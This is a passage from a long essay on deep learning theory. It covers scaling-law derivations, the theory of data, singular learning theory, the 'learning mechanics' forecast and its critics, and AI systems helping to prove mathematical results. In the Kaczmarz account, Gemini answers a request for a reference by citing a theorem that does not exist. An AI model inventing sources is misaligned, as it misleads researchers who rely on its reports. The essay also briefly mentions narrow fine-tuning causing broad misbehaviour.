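2. **Noise.** In a sample of P tokens, random error in the estimated correlations is about 1/√P. A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than this error, so it can make use of context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)).
3. **Uncertainty.** With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as n^(−g).
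4. **Loss.** Putting the usable distance from step 2 into step 3 shows that the loss above its floor falls as P^(−g/(2c)).

| Dataset | c | g | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, a hundred times as much text should make the usable context about 14 times as long and cut the excess loss by about 57%.

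Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate. On TinyStories, the 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range for fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points on the curve, and on WikiText it did so for all 8. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When the researchers rescaled the curves for each context length accordingly, the curves nearly matched, which would be unlikely if the mechanism were wrong.

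This is the most impressive derivation so far, because the researchers adjusted neither number to fit the scaling curve. But they had to estimate g from the losses of networks trained on the largest dataset available, because there are far too many possible contexts to calculate it by counting words. Several kinds of network gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. To predict the exponent for a new dataset, someone would still have to train at least one good model.

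The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. This seems to hold for transformers, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. In their tests the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The correlations in WikiText fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent may change at larger scales even for that dataset.

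In a related objection, Liu and Gore say that exponents between 0.14 and 0.19 match early training, when the model's predictions are still vague, and that the loss later falls faster, with an exponent near one-third. If so, each theory could be right about a different stage of training. The obvious test would be to train large models for a long time on datasets with very different values of g and c. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that the exponents will differ across datasets, while Liu and Gore's implies that they will converge.

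A simpler calculation applies to larger collections of text, but only for a much cruder model. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived the exact loss of a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, as a function of the model's width, the vocabulary size and the distribution of token frequencies. Their predictions closely matched experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText.

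### The case for a theory of data

A reader commenting on Chan's *Quick Paper Review* argued for looking at the data more generally. Theory of the learner is already sophisticated, the reader argued, but it explains little about the best language models, which suggests that the important complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from the loss functions for the three tasks.

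Different kinds of natural data have much structure in common, which the no-free-lunch theorem implies is necessary for one method to succeed on so many of them. Simon and colleagues list several regularities. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common. Many images and sounds have power-law spectra, with most of their variation in broad patterns and steadily less in fine detail. Images and text are also hierarchical, since objects have parts and sentences contain phrases. Bahri and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may depend only on such large-scale properties. If so, a theory could ignore nearly everything else about the data. Cagnetta and colleagues' two exponents summarize properties of this kind.

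However, a power law in the loss does not prove that the data has one. Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks through graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

Similarities between trained models provide less direct evidence. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Other researchers have found similar internal representations in networks with different random starting weights, training objectives and even kinds of data. As language models improve, their representations also appear to grow more like those of vision models. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world.

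The strength of this evidence depends on how one measures similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) identified two sources of inflated scores. Some measures give wide networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs and so more chances of a high score by luck. After correcting for both, they found little evidence that the overall geometry of representations converges. Agreement about close neighbours remained, so two models may both place "wolf" next to "dog" but arrange other animals differently.

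*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that some large-scale relationships between items also converge, and that the convergence is weaker when the comparison requires exact distances to match. A theory could therefore still explain which items models treat as related, but the details of one model are less likely to carry over to another.

Chan was unconvinced by the reader's argument. The random-label experiment, Chan said, had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must consider what the network is learning, so theorists deserve little credit for pointing to the data after another decade of work. Good generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. Above all, Chan asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists, in the data or anywhere else.

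Nothing guarantees that a theory of data is possible. Natural data might have a few simple statistics that determine the average loss and a vast number of complicated ones that determine everything else. The scaling results are fairly good evidence for the claim about average loss, but they leave the claim about everything else open. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation surely needs both, since it uses statistics of the text but works only for learners that exploit context quickly.

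### Why a predictable loss does not predict an ability

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are unrelated to any given skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average then falls by 0.00004 nats. That is less than a thousandth of the difference between the two Chinchilla forecasts in the table, so nobody could tell from the loss that the model had learned the skill.

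The skills account shows how individual abilities could appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. Each skill adds a small step to the loss curve, and thousands of steps at different times add up to a power law. Someone who knew the frequency of every skill could predict the order in which the skills appear, but the curve doesn't contain that information.

On tasks that need a long series of correct choices, steady improvement in accuracy per token can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. For a 50-token answer with independent errors, raising the accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.5% to 61%.

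Two models with the same loss can also have different strengths. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that the Chinchilla researchers also checked their conclusions on such tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with equal loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning. The loss in the formula is even less directly related to behaviour such as deceiving a user, because that behaviour depends on later training and on what the user asks.

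### The three tests

Fitted scaling laws can predict loss in advance, but Mlodozeniec and Frei's results show that a forecast far beyond the data deserves little trust unless it comes with a range. Of the proposed explanations for these laws, Cagnetta and colleagues' comes closest to passing the prediction test. It gives how fast loss falls with more data, but not the coefficient or the floor, so it cannot forecast a loss by itself.

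Scaling laws have influenced more expensive decisions than any other regularity in deep learning. The Chinchilla law persuaded developers to train smaller models on more text, and they can use the same formula to work out how much extra training is worth paying for to make a model cheaper to run. They would have made the same choices without any of the theoretical derivations of these laws. Li and Maddison's model may be an exception, since it came from theory and can help engineers choose batch size and model size together when time and memory are limited.

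Researchers found the scaling laws in large transformers, and superposition theory has support from models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The derivation from language statistics has so far passed tests only at academic scale. It might also hold for the largest models, but their developers would have to test it.

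## The 2026 forecast of a scientific theory, and its critics

The theories behind μP, Muon and the scaling exponents each cover one part of training. Before most of them existed, researchers were already arguing about whether such theories could together form a science. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, accepted an award at the NIPS conference with a talk that compared the field's methods to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

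LeCun agreed that understanding is valuable but said that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He said that attacking a successful field because its theory lags behind is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought the attitude was dangerous. In his view, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because they preferred provable methods and neural network training had no guarantee of converging.

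The warning about guarantees is sound, and Barak recalls a similar case, a 1992 argument against neural networks. The history is more mixed than LeCun suggests. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves before anyone produced them. Turing also described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. And LeCun lists only inventions that theory eventually explained, so his list can't show how often theory follows invention.

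### How long the theory of heat took

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, and Clausius and Kelvin put the theory into roughly its modern form around 1850, by which time engines had improved enormously without it.

Carnot's central result, in its later form, is that no engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work:

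greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C give a limit of 16%. Steam at 200 °C raises the limit to 34%. Watt's engines managed only a few per cent, so the bound was loose, but it told designers which quantity to change. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to compromise a great deal, but the attempt led to the diesel engine, more than a century after Watt's patent.

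The precedent supports LeCun's view of the order of events but gives no reason to expect a theory soon. Counting from around 2012, when neural networks started to dominate image recognition, a delay of 55 years would put deep learning's equivalent of Carnot's theory around 2067. But one case isn't enough to predict a date, and experiments on networks are much faster than experiments on engines.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the alchemy label has stuck and that the success of scaling has reduced the need for explanations. When a bigger model reliably does better, engineers can often make progress without knowing why. Simon and colleagues, though optimistic, accept Rahimi's description of the present, writing that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

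### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper by fourteen researchers, calls the theory it foresees "learning mechanics", after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. The theory would describe the course of training through a few overall measurements, such as the loss and the sharpness, without following individual weights. It is meant to make numerical predictions that an experiment could refute, and to favor accuracy in typical cases over guarantees for the worst one. Carnot's theorem, by contrast, limits the efficiency of every possible heat engine but does not predict how well a typical one will run.

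One of their examples is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no curve σ. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks exactly, for suitably prepared inputs and starting weights. The task then splits into independent patterns, each with a strength s that the network has to reproduce. A two-layer network represents each strength as a product of two weights, u = ab. If the two weights start out equal and the learning rate is very small, then

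rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

In a one-layer network the rate is simply s − u. The extra factor of u makes the two-layer network slow to start, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both begin near zero. If u starts at 0.001, the times until the network has learned half of each pattern are as follows, in arbitrary units:

| Strength of pattern | One layer | Two layers |
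|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 11.0 |

The two-layer network learns strong patterns first and weak ones, which are more likely to be noise, much later, whereas the one-layer network learns them all at the same pace. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and that more layers or smaller starting weights strengthen this bias. Other researchers have suggested that the bias helps networks generalise. But the exact solution applies only to networks that compute nothing but weighted sums of their inputs, and no company would deploy such a network.

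They also describe the "discretization hypothesis", which many theorists believe but have not proved. According to this hypothesis, a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecaster's grid approximates the atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves money and memory but otherwise only makes a network worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not get in any other way would disprove the hypothesis.

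### Ten problems for the next decade

The most specific part of the forecast is a list of ten open questions, which Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be able to solve within a decade:

1. What are simple, solvable models of learning that is both deep and nonlinear?
2. What would a theory of natural data look like?
3. Does deep learning minimise some measure of a function's complexity?
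4. How should one define the features that a network learns?
5. Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?
6. Can theorists understand, and eliminate, all hyperparameters?
7. Can they predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance?
8. How is the curvature of the loss related to architecture, features and generalisation?
9. What makes a good optimiser?
10. In what sense do differently trained models learn similar representations?

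Some of these would be easy to judge in 2036. For the seventh, a theorist could publish predicted exponents for a new dataset and architecture, and somebody else could then train the models to check them. Cagnetta and colleagues have already come close to this for small collections of text. The second and fourth are much harder to judge, because a theory of natural data can be partly right, and researchers could adopt a definition of "feature" that isn't very useful. The people who made the forecast could therefore think it had come true while sceptics see little change.

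Learning mechanics would not explain which procedure a particular network has learned, or why it gave a particular answer. Simon and colleagues leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, because functions with a human meaning "resist mathematical characterization". They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology.

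The forecasters hope that a theory of training will help interpretability research. Interpretability researchers usually assume, for example, that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and that only a few concepts are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold, which would help researchers who could otherwise rely on a false one and misread what a network is doing.

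### The objections they answer

One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one, so there may not be one. Simon and colleagues reply that networks became successful only recently, that researchers now have far more working systems to experiment on, and that people from physics, neuroscience and other fields have joined the search. The second point is the strongest, because nobody could have discovered the edge of stability or the scaling laws by thinking about networks from the 1990s. Simon and colleagues also note that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop, which is a good answer to the claim that a theory will never come but gives little reason to expect ten solved problems by 2036.

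A second objection is that theorists understand only systems that are very primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models will take a long time. In the near term they expect "local theories" of particular components, citing work on hyperparameter scaling, optimisers and a method for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. This reply is convincing because some of these local theories are already in use. Simon and colleagues also count empirical scaling laws as local theories, which is generous because those laws came from measurement.

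A talk by another theorist, Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, shows how far there is to go. Telgarsky asks when gradient descent provably learns features, meaning that it needs fewer examples than the linearised network does. One known result concerns a two-layer network learning whether the first two bits of its input agree. This is a two-bit parity, the easiest interesting case of the problem that gradient descent fails to solve when the parity is large. The result does not hold for parities of three or more bits, or if the network starts from standard random weights. Other results cover special data or modified versions of gradient descent. Telgarsky lists the answer as unknown for practical networks and transformers.

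Theorists could get around this difficulty by assuming, rather than proving, that gradient descent finds a solution with low loss and low complexity of some kind. Others could then try to prove or refute the assumption. Computer scientists often take the same approach when they assume that P ≠ NP and work out the consequences. Telgarsky suggests this as a general way forward. It would let theorists study realistic networks sooner, but every result would depend on having guessed the right measure of complexity.

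Simon and colleagues give their weakest reply to the objection that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which microscopic theories can't describe. They say that all three levels of study will probably be necessary, which is reasonable but concedes the objection for now. For example, they assign to the psychology of models the finding that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. A developer would badly want to know about this before training, but couldn't foresee it from the quantities that learning mechanics predicts so far, such as loss and sharpness.

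They answer two more objections, that the field needs a theory of data instead and that AI systems will produce the theory before people do.

### Chan's review and partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan praised the paper and recommended it to newcomers, but found its case for *some* theory stronger than its case for a useful or broad one. Chan wrote that, apart from μP, learning mechanics had so far been used mainly to produce more learning mechanics, which mostly explained facts people already knew.

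That criticism was too harsh even on the evidence available at the time. Schaipp and colleagues used schedule calculations to predict ratios between learning rates before the experiments, and Muon's update rule came from a mathematical problem. But the criticism fairly describes most of the field, including much of the work on the edge of stability.

Chan also objects that learning mechanics isn't ambitious enough. Some interpretability researchers hope to recover the algorithms inside a particular network accurately enough to audit it, which learning mechanics doesn't offer. Chan concludes that even if learning mechanics did everything its supporters hope, it would fall short of being "a scientific theory of deep learning", because it doesn't try to cover the whole subject. Chan is right about the title, but this is not a reason to think the narrower theory will fail. Engineers use fluid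 mechanics to build aeroplanes even though it doesn't explain why a particular eddy formed.

In the comments, Chan argued that much simpler work had been more productive than all of deep learning theory. Toy models of superposition had inspired sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate the concepts that overlap in superposition. At least one leading company uses versions of these tools in production. The toy models are a good example of theory without heavy mathematics, but they also support the paper's case, since small models that people can fully analyse are one of its five kinds of evidence.

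Three days later, Chan published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Much of Chan's pessimism had come from a belief that the field had no coherent, successful tradition, and the history of μP showed otherwise. Chan had sometimes shrugged when mathematically minded students asked what to study, but would now suggest this work first.

The retraction was narrower than its title suggests. Chan still considered the strong version of the forecast far from established. In that version, a theory would explain why training generalises, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn. A reader remarked that μP did not seem likely to lead to understanding relevant to safety, and Chan agreed that it probably wouldn't.

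### Being left behind

Whether theory has failed depends partly on what theorists are trying to do. Telgarsky's slides set out three roles for them, paraphrased from the statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan:

- **Analysing existing methods and rules of thumb.** Theorists who do this must "accept being left behind", because practitioners will have moved on.
- **Designing new algorithms.**
- **Rigour and beautiful mathematics.** Here theorists can "enjoy being behind".

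Of the successes, Muon belongs to the second role and most generalisation bounds to the first or third. μP began in the third, with a classification of infinite limits, and ended up in the second. Work can therefore move between roles, and a funder who paid only for new algorithms in 2018 might have missed μP.

Telgarsky also asks why academics did not discover a small version of o1, the OpenAI model that made long written reasoning central to language models. An inexpensive experiment on chess might have revealed the idea. He worries that universities are slow, averse to risk and complacent. He suggests that theorists routinely use computing hardware, and asks them to consider whether a thousand dollars is better spent on an experiment or a proof. Simon and colleagues similarly advise beginners to do experiments frequently, so the forecast and its sceptics hardly differ on this point.

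### Does safety require a theory?

Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) quotes an essay in which the theorist Mikhail Belkin calls a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk". By theory he means finding measurable quantities and describing their patterns, as physicists do, rather than proving rigorous theorems. He doubts that anyone could control such complicated systems, or counter them in adversarial situations, without understanding their principles. He also thinks the task is feasible, because networks succeed by exploiting patterns common to many kinds of data.

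Belkin's idea of theory is very close to learning mechanics, which is a problem for the safety argument because laws about averages, like the generalisation bounds, do little to rule out the rare failures that an adversary looks for. Similarly, thermodynamics limits how much work a steam engine can do, but whether its boiler bursts depends on the plates and rivets. Engineers made boilers safer largely by testing materials, inspecting boilers and writing design codes.

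Theory could still help indirectly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most current methods for aligning a model, meaning getting it to behave as its developers intend, work by changing its training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Developers can observe the data and the behavior, but they have little theory of the steps between them. If the argument is right, a theory of how data shape structure would be useful to developers even if it offered no guarantees.

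### Singular learning theory

*You Are What You Eat* draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed before the current boom. The theory's main idea is that a network's number of weights is a bad measure of its complexity, because many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Simon and colleagues say that the theory's followers share their goal but use different tools.

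The product of two weights in the deep linear example shows this. Suppose the right output is always zero. An ordinary two-weight model with loss a² + b² is exactly right only when a = b = 0. The two-layer network has loss (ab)², so it is exactly right whenever a = 0 or b = 0. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 0.008% of the settings give the ordinary model a loss below 0.0001, compared with 5.6% for the two-layer network. The share of good settings is therefore about 700 times as large in the two-layer network, even though both models have two weights.

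In general, the share of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of weights, so it is 1 for a model with two weights. It is ½ for the two-layer network, and in larger networks it can be far below half the number of weights.

Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and gradually favours those that fit the data. A solution that fills more of the space starts with more belief. With n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

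n × loss + λ ln n

For example, with 10,000 examples, a simple solution with a loss of 0.52 and λ = 10 scores about 5,290, and a complicated one with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50 scores about 5,460. The lower score wins, so the simple solution is favored. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 52,100 and 50,600, which favors the complicated solution. The switch comes at around 20,000 examples and is quite sudden. Some researchers think real training goes through a series of such transitions, which might explain why abilities can appear abruptly.

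The formula makes precise Wilson's suggestion that simple solutions occupy more of the space of weights. Applying it to a real network requires an estimate of λ near the weights that training found. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, cites a 2025 paper by Lau, Furman and colleagues on the "local learning coefficient", a complexity measure for this purpose. Roughly, one samples slightly different weights and records how much the loss rises. If the loss hardly rises in most directions, the solution is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

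A reader of Chan's retraction asked whether the theory had already explained why overparameterised networks generalise. A defender of the theory said it hadn't. The theory shows that Bayesian learning with very large models *need not* generalise badly, and knowing this earlier would have saved theorists years of confusion. But nobody trains networks by Bayesian learning, and showing that good generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens. The defender expects the volumes of different regions to govern gradient descent to a significant degree, but said this has yet to be shown.

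Another critic raised a problem within the Bayesian theory. The formula keeps the terms that dominate when n is very large and drops the rest, but an overparameterised network is trained on few examples for its size. The critic guessed that networks already generalise correctly before the λ ln n term outweighs the dropped terms. The defender replied that physicists routinely use such approximations successfully and that only experiments can show where they are valid. The critic disagreed, saying that one can also estimate the missing terms or work out particular cases, and doubted that current methods measure λ accurately.

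Language models have more examples than weights, which should help the theory's case. But ln n grows very slowly and is only about 30 for ten trillion tokens, so a dropped term could matter without being enormous. The critic's question is a good one because calculations in small networks could answer it and show whether the theory applies to the cases people care about. At present, singular learning theory offers an attractive explanation of how huge models can be simple, which is all its defender claimed for it.

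### What they disagree about

The optimists and the sceptics are often talking about different outcomes:

| Outcome | The forecast | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Some theory that makes numerical predictions | Already emerging | Chan finds this the best-supported claim |
| Help with choosing training settings | Already here, and growing | Chan accepts μP as a clear case but few others |
| Answers to the ten questions | Within about a decade | Telgarsky's open problems suggest a long way to go |
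| An account of a whole language model | After "considerable time", with no date | Chan considers it far from established |
| Control of the risks from particular systems | A hope, partly through interpretability | Belkin considers theory a prerequisite |

Little in the first row is still disputed. In the second, the dispute is about how many engineers benefit and how much, which one could investigate by asking them. Only the third row contains a dated prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Several of the more technical questions, such as those about scaling exponents and optimisers, will probably have good partial answers by 2036, while the questions about data and features will probably still be open. Researchers have produced local theories quickly since 2021, but mostly where they could find a single number to predict.

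Nobody has offered a date for the last two rows. Companies are already releasing powerful models. If Belkin is right that managing the risk requires a theory, the theory could arrive too late to help with these models, even if all ten questions are settled on time.

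## Whether AI systems will produce the theory

It took people 55 years to get from Watt's steam engine patent to Carnot's analysis of heat engines. A theory of deep learning might arrive much sooner than such precedents suggest, because in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Whether it does depends on how much of the missing theory consists of proofs.

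### Two famous problems

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it.

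Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Quanta Magazine, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), contrasted this effort with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Progress was still fast. In August, a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a longstanding partial result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

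People did less in the second case, the invariant subspace problem. It concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps its axis to itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published an operator that does not. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credits the paper and the Lean proof to an internal Claude model, while its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The proof passed three independent checkers.

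### Results closer to deep learning

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper on gradient descent and asked it to improve the main theorem (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*). The paper was the first version of *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, in which Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) ask whether each step of gradient descent on a convex loss lowers the loss by no more than the step before. If so, someone who stops training at a plateau won't miss a big improvement just after it.

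If the sharpness never exceeds L, the descent lemma guarantees that gradient descent lowers the loss at any learning rate below 2/L, but near that limit a later fall can be larger than an earlier one. One example is a loss that equals ½x² for x ≤ 1 and continues as a straight line of slope 1, so that L = 1. With a learning rate of 1.8 and a start at x = −1.8, the loss goes from 1.62 to 0.94 to 0.06, falling by 0.68 and then by 0.88.

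The first version of the paper proved that this can't happen for learning rates up to 1/L and that it can happen above 1.75/L. In about 18 minutes, GPT-5 Pro correctly proved that the safe range extends to 1.5/L. Barzilai and colleagues had already extended it to 1.75/L in their second version, which GPT-5 Pro had not seen. Bubeck thought some experts could have matched GPT-5 Pro's result in hours. OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for longer, later derived the 1.75/L limit from the question alone.

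The same collection includes an open problem from the 2012 Conference on Learning Theory. In a growing network, every member has a hidden attractiveness of either 1 or w, and newcomers tend to attach themselves to members whose neighbours are attractive. Can someone work out w from one snapshot of the network, without seeing the labels? GPT-5 proved that the share of members with a single connection approaches

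3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1))

This share rises from 2/3 when w = 1 towards 3/4 as w grows, so one can estimate w by measuring the share. GPT-5 did not show how quickly the estimate improves with the size of the network, which was also part of the original problem.

By December 2025 a model could supply every proof in a paper. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) addresses a 2019 question about whether one more example always reduces the average error of a learner estimating the spread of a bell curve. The answer isn't obvious, since extra data made the linear regression near the double-descent peak much worse. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro proved that the error always falls, and extended the result to many dimensions. The expected error is about 0.36 nats with four examples and about 0.23 with five. Sellke and Yin asked simple follow-up questions,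 checked the proofs and edited the text.

In August 2026, Ma and Chen published *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent*, with a proof that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed under their guidance. On smooth convex losses, plain gradient descent has an error of about 1/T after T steps. A carefully chosen schedule of learning rates improves this to about 1/T^1.27, and Nesterov's method, which adds momentum, achieves 1/T². Ma and Chen showed that no schedule fixed in advance can guarantee better than about 1/T^1.93, so schedules alone can't match Nesterov's method. *Improved Gradient Descent Lower Bounds Beyond Nesterov* (2026) strengthened the limit a month later, also with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, according to *Peppy* (2026).

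The models had clear limits, at least in mid-2026. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed to prove its main theorem in June when given only the statement. The first author had found a long proof, and a language model then helped shorten it.

### The oldest form of stochastic gradient descent

Dereziński and Dong (2026) give an unusually full account of one such result in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by taking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. Suppose the equations are x = 1 and x + y = 3, and the starting point is (0, 0). Using the second equation gives (1.5, 1.5), then the first gives (1, 1.5), and then the second gives (1.25, 1.75). With more steps, the points approach the solution, (1, 2). If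 the algorithm picks its equations at random, it is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with each equation as a training example.

Write the system as Ax = b, with solution x\*, and let x_T be the point after T steps from zero. Theorists wanted to know how large T must be to guarantee, for every solvable system, that

average of ‖A(x_T − x\*)‖² ≤ ε‖A‖²‖x\*‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. They had a good answer only for a modified algorithm that returns the average of all the points it has visited:

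| What the algorithm returns | Steps needed | Steps for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all points | About 1/ε | About 1 million |
| Last point, earlier result | About 1/ε^(4/3) | About 100 million |
| Last point, new result | 3/ε | 3 million |

The first two rows leave out constants. Dereziński and Dong had obtained the earlier result by reducing the problem to an inequality, which ChatGPT then proved. Their reduction turned out to be the weak part of the argument, because no proof of the inequality could have improved the 4/3 by more than a tiny amount.

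They then gave the whole problem to two models. ChatGPT replied after 93 minutes that the question appeared to be open. Gemini claimed after several hours that 1/ε steps were enough, but its argument had gaps, and when they pressed it for a reference, it cited a theorem that does not exist. But it had connected the problem to a branch of mathematics that the two researchers did not know. They summarised the idea in a short document and gave it to ChatGPT, which tested the key inequality numerically and then proved it.

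The idea is to write the error after T steps as the difference between applying a certain averaging operation T times and applying it T + 1 times. If the operation were multiplication by a number y between 0 and 1, the difference would be yᵀ − yᵀ⁺¹. Consider the whole series of such differences:

(1 − y) + (y − y²) + … + (yᵀ − yᵀ⁺¹) = 1 − yᵀ⁺¹

The T + 1 terms add up to at most 1, and the last is the smallest, so it is at most 1/(T + 1). This argument fails for the real operation, which acts on matrices, because the order of multiplication matters. ChatGPT instead compared a product of T + 1 random steps with the same product missing one step, and averaged over which step was missing. A standard tool from complex analysis then gave an upper bound of 3/(T + 1).

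This is a neat theorem, but it changes no decisions, because users of the algorithm already returned the last point, as engineers who train networks do. Averaging mainly served to make proofs work. The theorem also settles a question about stochastic gradient descent in linear regression without noise, but not in networks. Dereziński and Dong think people would very likely have found a proof eventually.

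### What a proof checker cannot judge

Proving a stated theorem is only one part of building a theory. Somebody also has to find regularities worth explaining and choose the definitions and assumptions the proofs start from.

AI systems are well suited to looking for regularities in small systems, where experiments take little computation and a wrong guess soon fails. ChatGPT's numerical test of the Kaczmarz inequality is a modest example. GPT-5 also wrote a simulation of networks with 100,000 members that confirmed its formula for w. The edge of stability came from similar work on small neural networks. Laws about large models take much more computation to find, because each data point requires a training run, and better reasoning doesn't remove the need for those runs.

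Lean can check a proof, but not whether its definitions and assumptions are useful. It would accept the classical bound that limits a network's generalisation gap to 15, because the theorem is correct, even though the bound is too large to be useful. It would also accept smoothed analysis, whose assumptions don't resemble real linear programs. Even a well-posed question can permit an easier reading than the one intended. Dereziński and Dong's prompt did not make fully explicit that the constant had to be the same for systems of every size, and Gemini sometimes chose the easier reading. A proof checker given that version would have accepted a correct proof of a much less interesting result.

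The evidence on whether models choose good concepts is mixed. In *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), a result in information theory, people supplied the overall strategy and the function that reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem with 14 variables. AI produced most of the new ideas after that. In the Kaczmarz case, Gemini chose a better framework than the experts had. Without a hint, GPT-5 counted the members with one connection. This was a good choice because in a closely related model that count carries no information about the hidden parameter.

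All of these choices served a question that people had already stated precisely. Several of the ten open questions in the 2026 forecast have not been stated that precisely. Nobody can ask a model to prove that networks learn certain features until somebody has defined a feature, and a definition can be exact without being useful. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding tend to ask for answers they don't need. If that is right, faster proofs will be least helpful for the questions that theorists don't yet understand well.

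### Faster theory and faster practice

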